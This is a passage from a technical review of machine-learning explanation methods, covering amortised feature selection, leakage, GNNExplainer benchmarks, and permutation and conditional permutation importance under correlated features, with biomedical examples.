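The result for BASE-X suggests that most of REAL-X's advantage comes from random masks rather than a better search. In the simulated data, REAL-X also selected the control flow feature every time, but it selected more irrelevant features than INVASE did. In one dataset, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

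If training succeeds completely, EVAL-X and REAL-X's predictor both give the true probability of each outcome for any set of known feature values. Real training falls short of this, especially for small selections. Random masks keep about 392 of the 784 pixels, so an evaluator almost never trains on a single pixel, and its 11.4% accuracy for L2X is partly a result of extrapolation. L2X's 96% accuracy is still misleading, because one pixel could not support it. The same extrapolation problem would affect a list of ten genes from a table of 20,000, since the evaluator would have trained on sets of about 10,000. Researchers could reduce the problem in a biomedical study by varying the share of features kept during training, so that some masks are as small as the lists they want to test.

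Jethani and colleagues also tested the methods on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half from patients with an enlarged heart. L2X's selections gave 75.0% accuracy with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays, shown in random order, by whether they provided enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X with 2.29, INVASE with 2.85 and L2X with 3.57. REAL-X tended to select the margins of the heart, which doctors use to judge its size. The ranking measures plausibility, so the EVAL-X results are better evidence that the other methods were encoding.

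*Don't be fooled* (2023) also recommends an evaluator trained on masked features, partly because a single evaluator can then score any explanation method. But an explanation can pass such a test without being faithful. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* built explanations from words statistically associated with the class a text classifier predicted, using only the classifier's predictions. For explanations of 10 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), EVAL-X did not detect a problem, and its accuracy rose with length until it matched the original 92.5%. EVAL-X accepts the selected words because they do support the prediction, but it cannot detect whether the classifier used them.

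### Selection without leakage

A selector with access to the whole record can also make the evidence look more one-sided than it is, and random masks do not prevent this. Suppose five of a patient's laboratory values point towards sepsis and five point away from it. If the selector shows only the first five, every value is genuine, but they suggest a much clearer case than the full record does.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand define the problem more generally in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024). A selector has label leakage if knowing which features it selected changes the probability of the outcome even when the values of those features are already known. It has feature leakage if the selection reveals something about the values of the features it did not select. Their example has two independent features, each 0 or 1, whose sum is the outcome.

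| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | What the selector shows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Feature 1 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Feature 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Feature 2 = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Knowing only that feature 1 equals 1 would normally narrow the outcome to 1 or 2. But this selector shows feature 1 only when both features are 1, so seeing feature 1 means the outcome must be 2. Every row looks different to the predictor, so it can be right every time while receiving less than half of the values.

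Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features it selects. They found no existing method that met this condition. They consider REAL-X an improvement but say it does not solve the underlying problem, because its selector still has access to the values it hides.

Their own method, called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), starts with every feature hidden. At each step, a network either stops or reveals more features based only on the values already revealed, much as a doctor orders tests one at a time. It can never hide a revealed feature again. In the chest pain example, SUWR would have to reveal troponin before it could use the result to choose between heart imaging and a chest X-ray, so troponin would appear in the explanation.

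SUWR guarantees that no leakage occurs, regardless of which networks it uses or how well they are trained. This guarantee is stronger than REAL-X's, but it means the first step cannot depend on the patient. The features revealed in that step may therefore be a good starting point for patients in general but have little effect on a particular prediction. The guarantee also does not show how another, already trained model works.

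The condition is stricter than many uses require. Any method that computes scores from a whole record and displays the top ten features can violate it, because a feature's absence from the list may reveal that its value was unremarkable. Readers can safely treat the list as a summary of a prediction made from the full record, but it is misleading to claim that the ten features are enough to make the prediction.

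### Random replacement values

Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, keeps joint training but makes removed features harder to recognise. Its selector gives each feature a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

z = mx + (1 − m)x̂

where x is the patient's value and x̂ is the same feature's value drawn at random from the data. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the average mask value. The penalty starts at zero and grows, so the network first learns to predict and only later has to leave features out.

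Ellinson and colleagues show that leakage is impossible if the mask values are exactly 0 or 1 and the random values fit the features that the selector kept, because the predictor then cannot distinguish real values from replacements. The working method meets neither condition, since it uses fractional masks and draws each feature separately, which can produce combinations that no real patient has. A predictor would have to learn how features normally occur together to exploit these combinations, which is much harder than recognising a zero. The selector also has access to the complete record, so the method does not satisfy Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition, and one-sided selection remains possible.

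Despite these gaps, the method identified the control flow feature in 100% of cases in the median test run, as did REAL-X. Its average stayed above 99.4% even when all the features were strongly correlated. It took about 5 seconds to train on 10,000 simulated cases and explain 10,000, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and well over an hour for INVASE.

Ellinson and colleagues then simulated outcomes from real, highly correlated bank customer data. In the three settings with a control flow feature, Hide&Seek had the best overall score, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. In a simpler setting, it found 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE found all of them without errors. Preventing encoding therefore does not solve the problem of correlated features, which is at least as serious in gene data.

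They also applied the methods to 572 breast tumours, using 100 genes to predict four molecular subtypes. Hide&Seek, REAL-X, INVASE and SHAP all ranked ESR1 and CCNB2 as the top two genes. ESR1 encodes the oestrogen receptor, which doctors use to classify breast tumours, so a reasonable ranking should include it. Neither gene was in L2X's top ten, where the scores were nearly equal. The other lists differed more below the top two, and Hide&Seek shared only five of its top ten genes with REAL-X and three with INVASE. The methods trained different networks, so the disagreement does not show which list is wrong, but genes further down any one list have little support.

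### Starting values, penalties and small changes to the graph

GNNExplainer tests its masks on a fixed network that was not trained to handle missing features, so a mask can score well because of how the network extrapolates to unusual inputs. The search can also arrive at different masks. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it may find only a local minimum, a mask that no small change would improve, although a very different mask might be better.

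Starting values matter most when features duplicate each other. If a model treats creatinine and urea as interchangeable, keeping either one preserves the prediction. The one that starts with the higher mask value may rank at the top while the other falls to near zero. Sloneker, Patel and colleagues (2024) note in *BetaExplainer* that GNNExplainer starts from a random edge mask and gives no measure of uncertainty. Their alternative learns a probability distribution for each edge's importance. In simulations, it explained the network more faithfully than existing methods on five of seven datasets. It was also more accurate when many node features were zero, as in single-cell gene data.

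The penalty setting can also change the ranking. In the sepsis example, λ = 0.1 raised lactate's mask value and lowered sodium's. The same step would raise both with λ = 0.01 and lower both with λ = 0.6. Researchers also have to decide how many features or edges to report. Ying and colleagues set the number of edges to the known size of the pattern in their tests with planted patterns. GNNExplainer recovered the patterns 17.1% more accurately on average than plain gradients and graph attention weights. A researcher with patient data does not know the right number, and so should report results for several settings.

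Small changes to the graph can also greatly change the explanation. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* that changing two edges could replace up to 70% of the edges in an explanation while the prediction stayed correct. They chose the changes deliberately, so random errors in a protein interaction database will usually do less damage.

### Tests on gene networks and other graphs

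In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) tested GNNExplainer on simulated gene networks with known signals. Each signal was a single gene, a hub gene and its neighbours, a pathway of genes that rise together, or a cascade in which activity increases from one level to the next. The trained networks classified every test case correctly, so poor explanations did not result from poor predictions.

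GNNExplainer was good at finding one relevant gene. Its top-ranked gene was correct 90% of the time for the single-gene signal and every time for the hub and the pathway. It was much worse at separating the whole signal from the background. The table shows the share of each method's total importance that fell on genes carrying the signal.

| Signal | GNNExplainer | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
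|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Pathway | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cascade | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Higgins and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer finds a set of genes sufficient to preserve the prediction rather than the full pathway. This would explain why it misses some of the signal, since a few genes from a redundant pathway may be enough. It does not explain why half of the importance falls on irrelevant genes. One possible reason is that only the penalties lower an irrelevant gene's mask value, and they may do so slowly. In the sepsis example, a feature with no effect would fall only from 0.50 to 0.44 in the first step. If the search stops early or the penalties are weak, many irrelevant genes keep small values that add up, and the ranking may be reliable for the first gene but not for the tenth.

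They also trained a cancer classifier on gene activity from 1,222 breast tissue samples, using a network of known protein associations, and measured how strongly each explanation concentrated around four well-known cancer genes, TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC. The enrichment ratio was between 4.4 and 11.2 for integrated gradients but below 0.3 for GNNExplainer, whose scores for BRCA1 rose with distance from the gene.

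This part of the study tests plausibility, because nobody knows whether the classifier relied on those four genes. It could have recognised cancer from other changes in gene activity. The result for integrated gradients also depends on the measure. When Higgins and colleagues measured how well each ranking separated the genes around a hub from all the others, integrated gradients had an AUROC of about 0.3, worse than guessing, compared with 0.4 for GNNExplainer and 0.6 for plain gradients. Integrated gradients apparently gave very high scores to a few genes near each hub and low scores to most of the rest. The simulated networks are therefore stronger evidence against GNNExplainer than the tumour data are.

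A larger benchmark gives a more favourable result for features. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight explanation methods on ten graph tasks, none of them biomedical. They altered features or edges in ranked order and recorded how often this lowered the model's output more than a random order did. A random ranking would score about 0.5, although it can score lower because ties count as failures.

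| Task | GNNExplainer, features | Integrated gradients, features | GNNExplainer, edges | Integrated gradients, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Classifying edges | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Predicting a number for nodes | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Predicting a number for edges | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

GNNExplainer's feature rankings were clearly better than random in classification, but its edge rankings were close to random in most tasks. Nerini and colleagues suggest that masking methods are noisier because they lack access to the model's internals. This explanation does not apply well to GNNExplainer, which learns its masks using gradients passed back through the network. It also would not account for why feature rankings did so much better than edge rankings.

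Nerini and colleagues also ran each method repeatedly on the same input. GNNExplainer scored between 0.96 and 0.99 for stability, where 1 means identical results, so its masks were very similar overall. But small differences can change the order of features with nearly equal scores. The researchers advise running the method several times. The simplest alternative multiplies each input by its gradient and gives the same result every time. It took about a hundredth of GNNExplainer's time or less, and matched or beat it on features and edges in every type of task.

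These results are most relevant to graphs whose nodes are patients with many recorded features. For such graphs, GNNExplainer's feature mask is a reasonable choice if gradients are unavailable for comparison. When the nodes are genes with one measurement each, the ranking comes from a mask over nodes, which the benchmark did not test separately. The simulations by Higgins and colleagues are more relevant to that case, and they favour integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation whenever the signal involves more than one gene.

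## How permutation importance works and what correlated features do to it

Permutation importance takes little computation and needs only a model's predictions for patients whose outcomes are known. Its main weakness is how it handles correlated features, which are common in clinical and gene data. Correlation can make an important feature look useless or inflate the score of a minor one.

### The algorithm

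In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) introduced permutation importance for this type of model. Each tree in the forest trains on a random sample of the cases, and the cases it doesn't use are called its out-of-bag cases. Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among each tree's out-of-bag cases, ran those cases down the tree and recorded its votes. He then added up the votes for each case and reported the percentage increase in misclassified cases after shuffling.

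Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the input to the whole model instead of to each tree, so their version works for any kind of model. In its usual form, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the model's loss L on a set of patients. The loss can be the share of wrong predictions, the mean squared error or another measure of error.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j among the patients and leave everything else in place, including the outcomes.
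3. Compute the loss again without retraining the model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times and average the results.

If Lⱼₖ is the loss after the k-th shuffle of feature j, the score is

importance of j = (1/K) Σₖ Lⱼₖ − L

Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of patients. Across five shuffles of lactate, it misclassifies 17%, 19%, 18%, 20% and 16%, an average of 18%, so lactate's permutation importance is 0.08.

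Fisher and colleagues mainly use the ratio of the two losses, where 2 means shuffling doubles the loss and 1 means it leaves the loss unchanged. For a single model and dataset, the ratio and the difference rank the features in the same order. Across models, the two rankings can differ, because the same rise in loss gives a larger ratio in a model with a lower loss before shuffling.

Repeating the shuffle reduces the influence of any one random order. Fisher and colleagues remove this influence by combining each patient's record with every other patient's value of the feature. Neither approach makes up for a small number of patients, such as the 24 in the ovarian cancer study.

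### What the score leaves out

A permutation importance score has no direction, so a high score for lactate does not show whether high lactate raises or lowers the predicted risk. Because the score is an average, a feature that is decisive for a few patients can rank below one that matters slightly for every patient.

A model can also rely on a feature without becoming more accurate. Suppose the outcome is w, and a model predicts w + 0.5n, where n is unrelated noise with variance 1. Every prediction depends on n, but the mean squared error is 0.25 both before and after shuffling n, so the permutation importance of n is zero. Researchers who want to detect this kind of reliance can measure how much the predictions change, whether or not they get worse. Permutation importance can even be negative, as in Fisher and colleagues' example of a model that treats a feature as positively correlated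 with the outcome when the correlation is negative.

Shuffling a feature also destroys its interactions with other features, according to the lecture slides *Interpretable Machine Learning*. This can be an advantage. In the earlier example, an illness occurs exactly when one of two markers is present without the other. If each marker is independently present in half of all people, neither predicts the illness alone, but shuffling either one reduces a perfect model's accuracy from 100% to 50%, so both score 0.5. The scores add up to 1.0, although the model's accuracy is only 0.5 above guessing, because each score includes the whole effect of the interaction.

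### Choosing the data and the loss

If a model has memorised noise in its training data, shuffling that noise increases its errors on those data, so a useless feature can get a high score. The same feature should score about zero on patients the model has not seen. *Permutation feature importance*, in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, therefore describes using held-out data to find the features that help a model generalise. A feature that scores well only on the training data may be causing the model to overfit.

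Fisher and colleagues prove that researchers can train a model and compute its importance scores on the same data if the sample is large enough for the complexity of the models they consider. A flexible network trained on thousands of genes from a few hundred patients is unlikely to meet this condition. Held-out data also show whether the model predicts well enough for a low score to be evidence that a feature is unimportant.

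The choice of loss can change which features appear in the ranking. In an example on diabetes data, scikit-learn uses a linear model with an R² of 0.356 on held-out patients, where R² is the share of the outcome's variation that the model explains. It shuffles each feature 30 times and lists those whose average importance is more than two standard deviations above zero. With R², the list contains a blood measurement called s5 (0.204), body mass index (0.176), blood pressure (0.088) and sex (0.056). With percentage error, sex is no longer on the list. The four R² importances add up to 0.524, more than the model's R² of 0.356, so they are not shares of its performance.

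Accuracy is a particularly poor metric for rare outcomes. Suppose 2% of patients die, and a model never gives anyone more than a 40% risk of death. With a 50% threshold, it predicts survival for everyone and is 98% accurate. If shuffling never raises a prediction above the threshold, every feature scores zero, even if the model is good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. AUROC or a loss that uses the predicted probabilities would avoid this problem.

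### Two models that agree on every patient

Suppose features x1 and x2 are identical, for example because a laboratory records the same measurement under two names. A third feature, w, is independent of them. All three have variance 1, and the outcome is x1 + 0.6w plus noise. Model A predicts x1 + 0.6w, and model B predicts 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.6w. The two models make the same prediction for every real patient because x1 and x2 are equal.

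*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that, for a linear model under squared loss, a feature with coefficient β has an expected score of 2β² times its variance. The factor of 2 arises because shuffling replaces a patient's value with another patient's, and the difference between two independent values has twice the variance of one. A shuffled feature is therefore worse than a missing one, because the model still uses a wrong value. This helps explain why scores can add up to more than a model's R².

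| Model | x1 | x2 | w | x1 and x2 shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x1 + 0.6w | 2 | 0 | 0.72 | 2 |
| B: 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.6w | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 2 |

In model A, x1 ranks first by a wide margin. In model B, w ranks first, although no patient's prediction has changed and w still has the same coefficient. Halving a feature's coefficient divides its score by four, so the two copies in model B score 0.5 each, and their total is 1 instead of the original 2. If a model spreads the same signal equally over ten copies, each scores 0.02 and their total is only 0.2. A pathway of ten genes that rise and fall together could therefore rank below a single independent gene with a much weaker effect.

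Shuffling the two features together, called grouped permutation, gives the correct total in both models, provided each patient receives both values from the same other patient. Shuffling x1 and x2 in different random orders gives model B a score of 1.5 instead of 2. The group's score can't be worked out from the individual scores, so it has to be computed separately.

The training method affects which model a researcher gets. A sparse linear model tends to resemble model A, because it keeps one feature from a correlated group. A random forest is more like model B. Breiman noted that a forest picks two identical variables about equally often, so both get the same score even though the second adds nothing once the first is known.

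His diabetes example shows how this affects a ranking. One variable had by far the highest score, and a forest that used it alone had an error rate of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all variables. Adding the second-ranked variable reduced the error only to 29.4%, because it carried some of the same information. Adding the third-ranked variable instead reduced it to 26.4%, so the two top-ranked variables were not the best pair to use.

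### An accurate model with no important feature

With enough correlated features, every score can be close to zero even when the model is accurate, which wrongly suggests that the model uses none of them. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* shows this on a public breast cancer dataset with many strongly correlated measurements. A random forest of 100 trees classifies about 97% of the test cases correctly, but shuffling any one feature in the training data lowers accuracy by at most 0.012. On the test data, the changes appear to be due to chance.

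When one feature is shuffled, the model can recover most of the lost information from features correlated with it, which lowers the shuffled feature's importance score. Measuring importance by accuracy probably lowers the scores further, since a shuffle can change many predicted probabilities without moving them past the threshold for a different diagnosis.

scikit-learn's remedy is to group the features by their correlations, keep one from each group and train a new forest. The new forest is also about 97% accurate, so the discarded features were largely redundant. However, the new scores describe a different model. The example also chooses the number of groups by eye, and its code simply keeps the first feature in each group. A high score for that feature is evidence that the group is useful, but no evidence that this feature is better than the ones the code discarded.

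Grouped permutation avoids retraining and describes the original model. However, the analyst must decide which features belong together, and the method does not rank features within a group. In gene data, where many genes are correlated to some degree, the groups may have to be very large.

### Impossible patients and inflated scores

Correlated features can also score too high. Shuffling ignores the relations between features, so it can create records of patients who could not exist. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men. Shuffling systolic blood pressure gives some patients a value below their diastolic pressure. The model must extrapolate to make predictions for such records, and any resulting errors count toward the shuffled feature's score.

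Model C, a third model for the earlier data, shows how large the effect can be. It predicts 3x1 − 2x2 + 0.6w, which equals x1 + 0.6w for every real patient because x1 and x2 are always equal. Its scores are 18 for x1, 8 for x2 and 0.72 for w. For a patient with x1 = x2 = 1 and w = 0, the model predicts 1. If a shuffle changes x1 to −1, it predicts −5, whereas a real patient with x1 = −1 and w = 0 would get −1. Shuffling x1 and x2 together keeps them equal and again gives a score of 2.

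Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, an expanded version of the paper by Hooker and Mentch, tested the problem in simulations. (This is Giles Hooker, not the Hooker who designed ROAR.) They generated ten features between 0 and 1 and computed the outcome as

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5x7 + 0.8x8 + 1.2x9 + 1.5x10 + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. All features were independent except x1 and x2, which had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. For each setting, they generated 2,000 cases, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks.

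With independent features, all three models ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear model kept the correct order, but the forest and the neural network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient. They often ranked x1 and x2 above x9 too, although x9 has a larger coefficient.

In a second version, they lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and varied the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even weak correlation made the two features look more important than x3, x4 and x5. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. With strong correlation, the average rank of x1 and x2 never fell below 5, where 10 is the most important, although the coefficients imply a rank of 4.

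To find out why permutation importance can overrate correlated features, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou simulated an outcome that depended only on x1, with a second feature, x2, strongly correlated with x1. On a plot of x1 against x2, real cases lie near the diagonal, where the two values are similar, while shuffled cases fill the whole square. Each tree in a random forest makes predictions for the empty corners by extending a region from the nearest data. Some trees extend a region with similar values of x1, and others extend one with similar values of x2. As a result, the forest correctly responds almost only to x1 near the diagonal, but its predictions in the corners also change with x2. Shuffling x2 moves cases into those corners, so x2 gets a higher score than it should. The neural networks' predictions in the corners instead varied widely from one trained network to the next.

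Hooker, Mentch and Zhou note that extrapolation does not account for the rise in the scores of both x1 and x2 in the main simulation, where each has its own effect on the outcome. The two features move together, so their combined signal is stronger than that of x3, and the forest splits on them more often. In the breast cancer data, by contrast, the features mostly repeat the same information, so the forest relies less on each one. Correlation between features can therefore either raise or lower their scores.

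Other simulations support the result for forests, but not always for neural networks. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann simulated 1,000 cases with four equally important features, two of them correlated. At correlations above 0.5, a random forest gave the correlated pair an average rank of about 1.5 and the independent pair about 3.5, where 1 is the most important. A support vector machine, another flexible model, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation. Correlation again raised the scores of x1 and x2 in the forest but barely changed them in the neural network, which explained about 99% of the variation in new data. A network that has learned an almost perfectly linear rule may also extrapolate well when the true rule is linear,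 but few biological relationships are that simple.

Borgonovo and colleagues also found severe inflation in real data. They predicted Boston house prices using a linear model that included products of pairs of features. The model explained about 92% of the variation in test data. The share of land zoned for large plots had the highest permutation score, about 220. When they replaced its values only with ones that roughly fitted the other features, the score fell to 0.72. The original score should have looked suspicious, because if features are independent and a model is accurate, shuffling one feature can't raise the squared error by more than twice the variance of the outcome, or about 169 here.

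The random forest was the least affected of their three models, the opposite of the result in the ten-feature simulation. So a researcher cannot assume that scores are reliable based on the type of model. The linear model did well in the earlier simulation because it had 2,000 cases with little noise, which was enough to estimate its coefficients accurately. Adding products of correlated features makes coefficients like those of model C much more likely.

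SHAP can have the same problem if it fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0, Borgonovo and colleagues found that SHAP gave the local tax rate a score of 448, and that the calculation used predictions as low as −1,000.

### Checking for extrapolation

A simple check is to compare the model's predictions before and after shuffling. In the Boston data, shuffling the land feature produced many predictions far outside the normal range of prices, and these largely disappeared when the replacement values were consistent with the other features. But the check can miss impossible patients if the model's predictions for them look ordinary. Forests usually make ordinary-looking predictions for such patients because they average outcomes from the training data.

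In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) developed a test for random forests based on the inputs instead. Each tree groups a shuffled case with certain training cases and uses their outcomes to make its prediction. The test measures how far the shuffled case is from these training cases, and compares this with the distance after shuffling a random feature that the researchers add before training. If the distance is clearly larger for the real feature, the forest is extrapolating.

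In one of their simulations, eight features had equal coefficients. Six of them formed two groups of three with a correlation of 0.75 within each group, and the other two were independent. Permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, and the test correctly flagged the other six. Conditional permutation importance, which uses only replacement values that fit a case's other features, ranked the two independent features first. Neither order matches the equal coefficients. The two scores measure different things, because the conditional one excludes information that other features also carry.

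The test is least useful on data with many features, where biomedical researchers need it most. Foote and Krizanc tried it with 50 to 150 cases and found that it lost its ability to detect extrapolation as the number of features rose from 10 to 250. Distances become less informative when there are many features, and one gene dataset they mention has 12,600 genes for 136 people. They suggest first combining the genes into a few groups, but then the scores no longer apply to single genes.

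### Does the score still describe the model?

One defence of permutation importance is that it correctly describes how a given model responds to shuffled inputs, even if those inputs are unrealistic. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou accept that summarising a fixed model's behaviour, which they call a "model audit", differs from estimating the true relation between features and outcome. They treat the scores as estimates of that relation and set the audit aside. Their simulations compare importance rankings with the coefficients that generated the data, so they do not show that the scores misdescribe the fitted forests.

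To test this defence on models A, B and C, suppose a laboratory mixes up its samples for x2, so that each patient receives someone else's result, while x1 stays correct. The mean squared error does not change in model A, rises by 0.5 in model B and by 8 in model C. These changes equal the permutation scores of x2. A hospital that wants to know which measurement errors would most increase a model's prediction error should therefore use the ordinary scores, including the large ones that come from extrapolation. Fisher and colleagues list this among the uses of such scores.

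The defence fails if the question is which features explain the model's predictions for real patients. The three models make identical predictions for all of these patients, but their feature rankings differ: x1 is first and x2 last in A, w is first in B, and x1 and x2 are far ahead of w in C. The differences come entirely from records that no correctly measured patient could have. For this question, the score of 2 for x1 and x2 together is more informative, because it is the same in all three models and computing it requires no impossible combination of x1 and x2.

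The defence also does not help a researcher who uses the ranking to choose genes for further study. The training data contained no patient with x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, so Model C's response to such a patient is a fact about the model but not evidence about the disease.

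## Conditional permutation and tests of statistical significance

Conditional permutation avoids creating impossible patients by replacing a feature only with values that fit the patient's other features. Strobl and colleagues introduced it in their 2008 paper *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. They used the split points of each tree to sort patients into groups with similar values of the correlated features, then shuffled the feature only within each group. Later versions work with any model.

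### Shuffling only the unpredictable part

Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, score a feature in four steps:

1. Train a second model, such as a random forest, to predict the feature from all the others.
2. Subtract each patient's predicted value from the actual one. The difference, called the residual, is the part that the other features cannot predict.
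3. Shuffle the residuals among the patients and add them to the predicted values.
4. Give the original model these new values and measure the rise in its loss. Repeat the shuffle and average the results.

Suppose a patient's creatinine is 2.1 and the second model predicts 1.8 from urea, age and other values, so the residual is 0.3. If shuffling the residuals gives this patient −0.2, the new value is 1.6, which still fits a patient with poor kidney function. Shuffling the creatinine values themselves might have given the patient a healthy person's 0.7.

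The original model needs no retraining, but every feature needs its own second model, so a table of 20,000 genes requires 20,000 of them. These second models also have to be accurate. When Chamma and colleagues restricted the random forest to trees one or two splits deep, the method produced too many false positives, presumably because the residuals still contained information shared with other features.

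Shuffling residuals assumes that prediction errors follow the same distribution for every patient, which is a poor assumption for yes-or-no features. If the second model gives a patient a 0.3 chance of having diabetes and the shuffle adds −0.6, the new value is −0.3, which is meaningless. The R package *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes other ways to generate replacement values, some of which can handle a mixture of numbers and categories.

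### Unique information is not reliance

Model A from the previous section predicts x1 + 0.6w and ignores x2, an exact copy of x1. Because x2 predicts x1 perfectly, every residual is zero and shuffling the residuals changes nothing. The conditional score of x1 is therefore 0, the same as that of x2, although the model uses x1 most. The feature w ranks first with a score of 0.72.

Models B and C get the same scores as A, which is an advantage over ordinary permutation. However, conditional scores cannot show which copy a model uses. They measure unique information, the part of a feature's contribution that the other features cannot replace.

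The score falls gradually as correlation rises. If x1 and x2 have correlation ρ, the conditional score of x1 in model A is

2(1 − ρ²)

The conditional permutation importance of x1 is 2 when the features are independent, 1.5 when their correlation is 0.5, and 0.38 when it is 0.9. Above a correlation of 0.8, x1 ranks below w, even though x1 has the larger coefficient.

Unique information is the right quantity for some decisions, such as Chamma and colleagues' example of whether a measurement is worth acquiring on top of others. A hospital that already measures urea may gain little from creatinine. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, show that under squared loss, conditional permutation targets the same quantity as retraining without the feature, apart from a factor of two. This holds for the best possible prediction rule, but not necessarily for a fitted model.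 If a fitted model ignores a useful gene, shuffling the gene cannot change the model's predictions, so the gene scores zero even if using it would have improved them.

Researchers looking for disease genes may not want to treat shared information as redundant, since every gene in a tightly correlated pathway could then score close to zero. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes two alternatives. Marginal importance is the improvement from using a feature alone instead of no features, which is 1 for both x1 and x2 in the example. Shapley importance averages the improvement in the same way as SHAP, which gives each copy 0.5. Du and colleagues' own method also divides shared information among correlated features, and in this linear example its scores for x1 and x2 also approach 0.5 as the correlation approaches 1. Both methods give x2 the same importance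 as x1, so they describe the data better than they describe model A.

### False positives among correlated features

Chamma and colleagues examined how often each method identifies a useless feature as important, and proved that ordinary permutation can give such a feature a positive score even with unlimited test data. Suppose the outcome is x1 plus noise, and x2 is useless but has a correlation of ρ with x1. A model trained on a limited number of patients might predict 0.9x1 + 0.1x2. The small weight on x2 partly makes up for the weight missing from x1, and shuffling x2 removes this compensation. The squared error rises by 0.02ρ, or 0.016 at a correlation of 0.8. More test patients only make this rise easier to detect, so a significance test will eventually flag x2 as important. Conditional permutation preserves the relation between x1 and x2, so the expected rise is zero.

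Their simulations agreed with the theory. In one, they generated 300 cases with 100 features in ten correlated groups. Only five features, each from a different group, affected the outcome. They trained a neural network and raised the correlation within groups from 0 to 0.8. As the correlation rose, ordinary permutation exceeded the intended 5% false-positive rate, while conditional permutation stayed at the target. The two methods ranked relevant features above irrelevant ones almost equally well, so the benefit of conditional permutation in this experiment was a better cut-off for selecting features. Because no group contained more than one relevant feature, the experiment did not test how the methods treat correlated relevant features.

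Chamma and colleagues also used records of 8,357 volunteers from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict age, mood, cognitive function and habits such as smoking from brain scans and social variables. For age, conditional permutation rejected 16 of 66 brain measurements that ordinary permutation had found important. They attribute the difference to false findings caused by correlation, but concede that this is hard to judge without knowing the correct answer. The 16 measurements could instead be related to age but redundant.

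A further simulation by Chamma and colleagues weakens their explanation. They combined the 671 real UK Biobank features with artificial outcomes. Both methods kept false positives at the target rate, which Chamma and colleagues attribute to the mostly low correlations in these data. Their earlier explanation could still be correct, because the brain measurements may be more strongly correlated with each other than the full set of features is.

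### Keeping replacement values in range

Adding a shuffled residual can push a value outside the range of the data, for example when a patient with a high predicted value receives a large positive residual. Borgonovo and colleagues prevent this by first converting each feature to the value with the same rank in a standard normal distribution. They predict the feature and shuffle the residuals on that scale, then convert the result back to the original scale.

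For example, suppose the other features predict a lactate level of 1.2 on the normal scale and the shuffled residual is −0.5. The new value is 0.7, which is at the 76th percentile, so the patient gets the lactate level at the 76th percentile of the data. Even an extreme value converts back to the highest or lowest level in the data.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution after the conversion. In the ten-feature simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the method's scores were close to the correct conditional scores for the linear model and the neural network, but varied more for the random forest. The correct score for x1 and x2 was 0.033, below the 0.044 for x7, which has half their coefficient. Conditional scores can therefore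 rank features differently from their coefficients, even when the scores are estimated perfectly.

Real data may not meet the copula condition. In the Boston housing data, the first method reduced the land feature's score to 0.72, but a second method, which uses knockoffs to generate replacement values, reduced it only to 54. Under Borgonovo and colleagues' theory, the two methods should agree when the theory's assumptions hold, so at least one assumption fails for these data.

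The condition also fails for features that are related but uncorrelated. Foote and Krizanc simulate two features as the horizontal and vertical positions of points on a circle. Knowing one position leaves only two possible values for the other, but these average to zero, so the second model always predicts zero and the residual is the whole feature. Shuffling the residuals is then the same as ordinary permutation, with or without the normal scale. Shuffling within groups of patients, as Strobl and colleagues proposed, would work better here.

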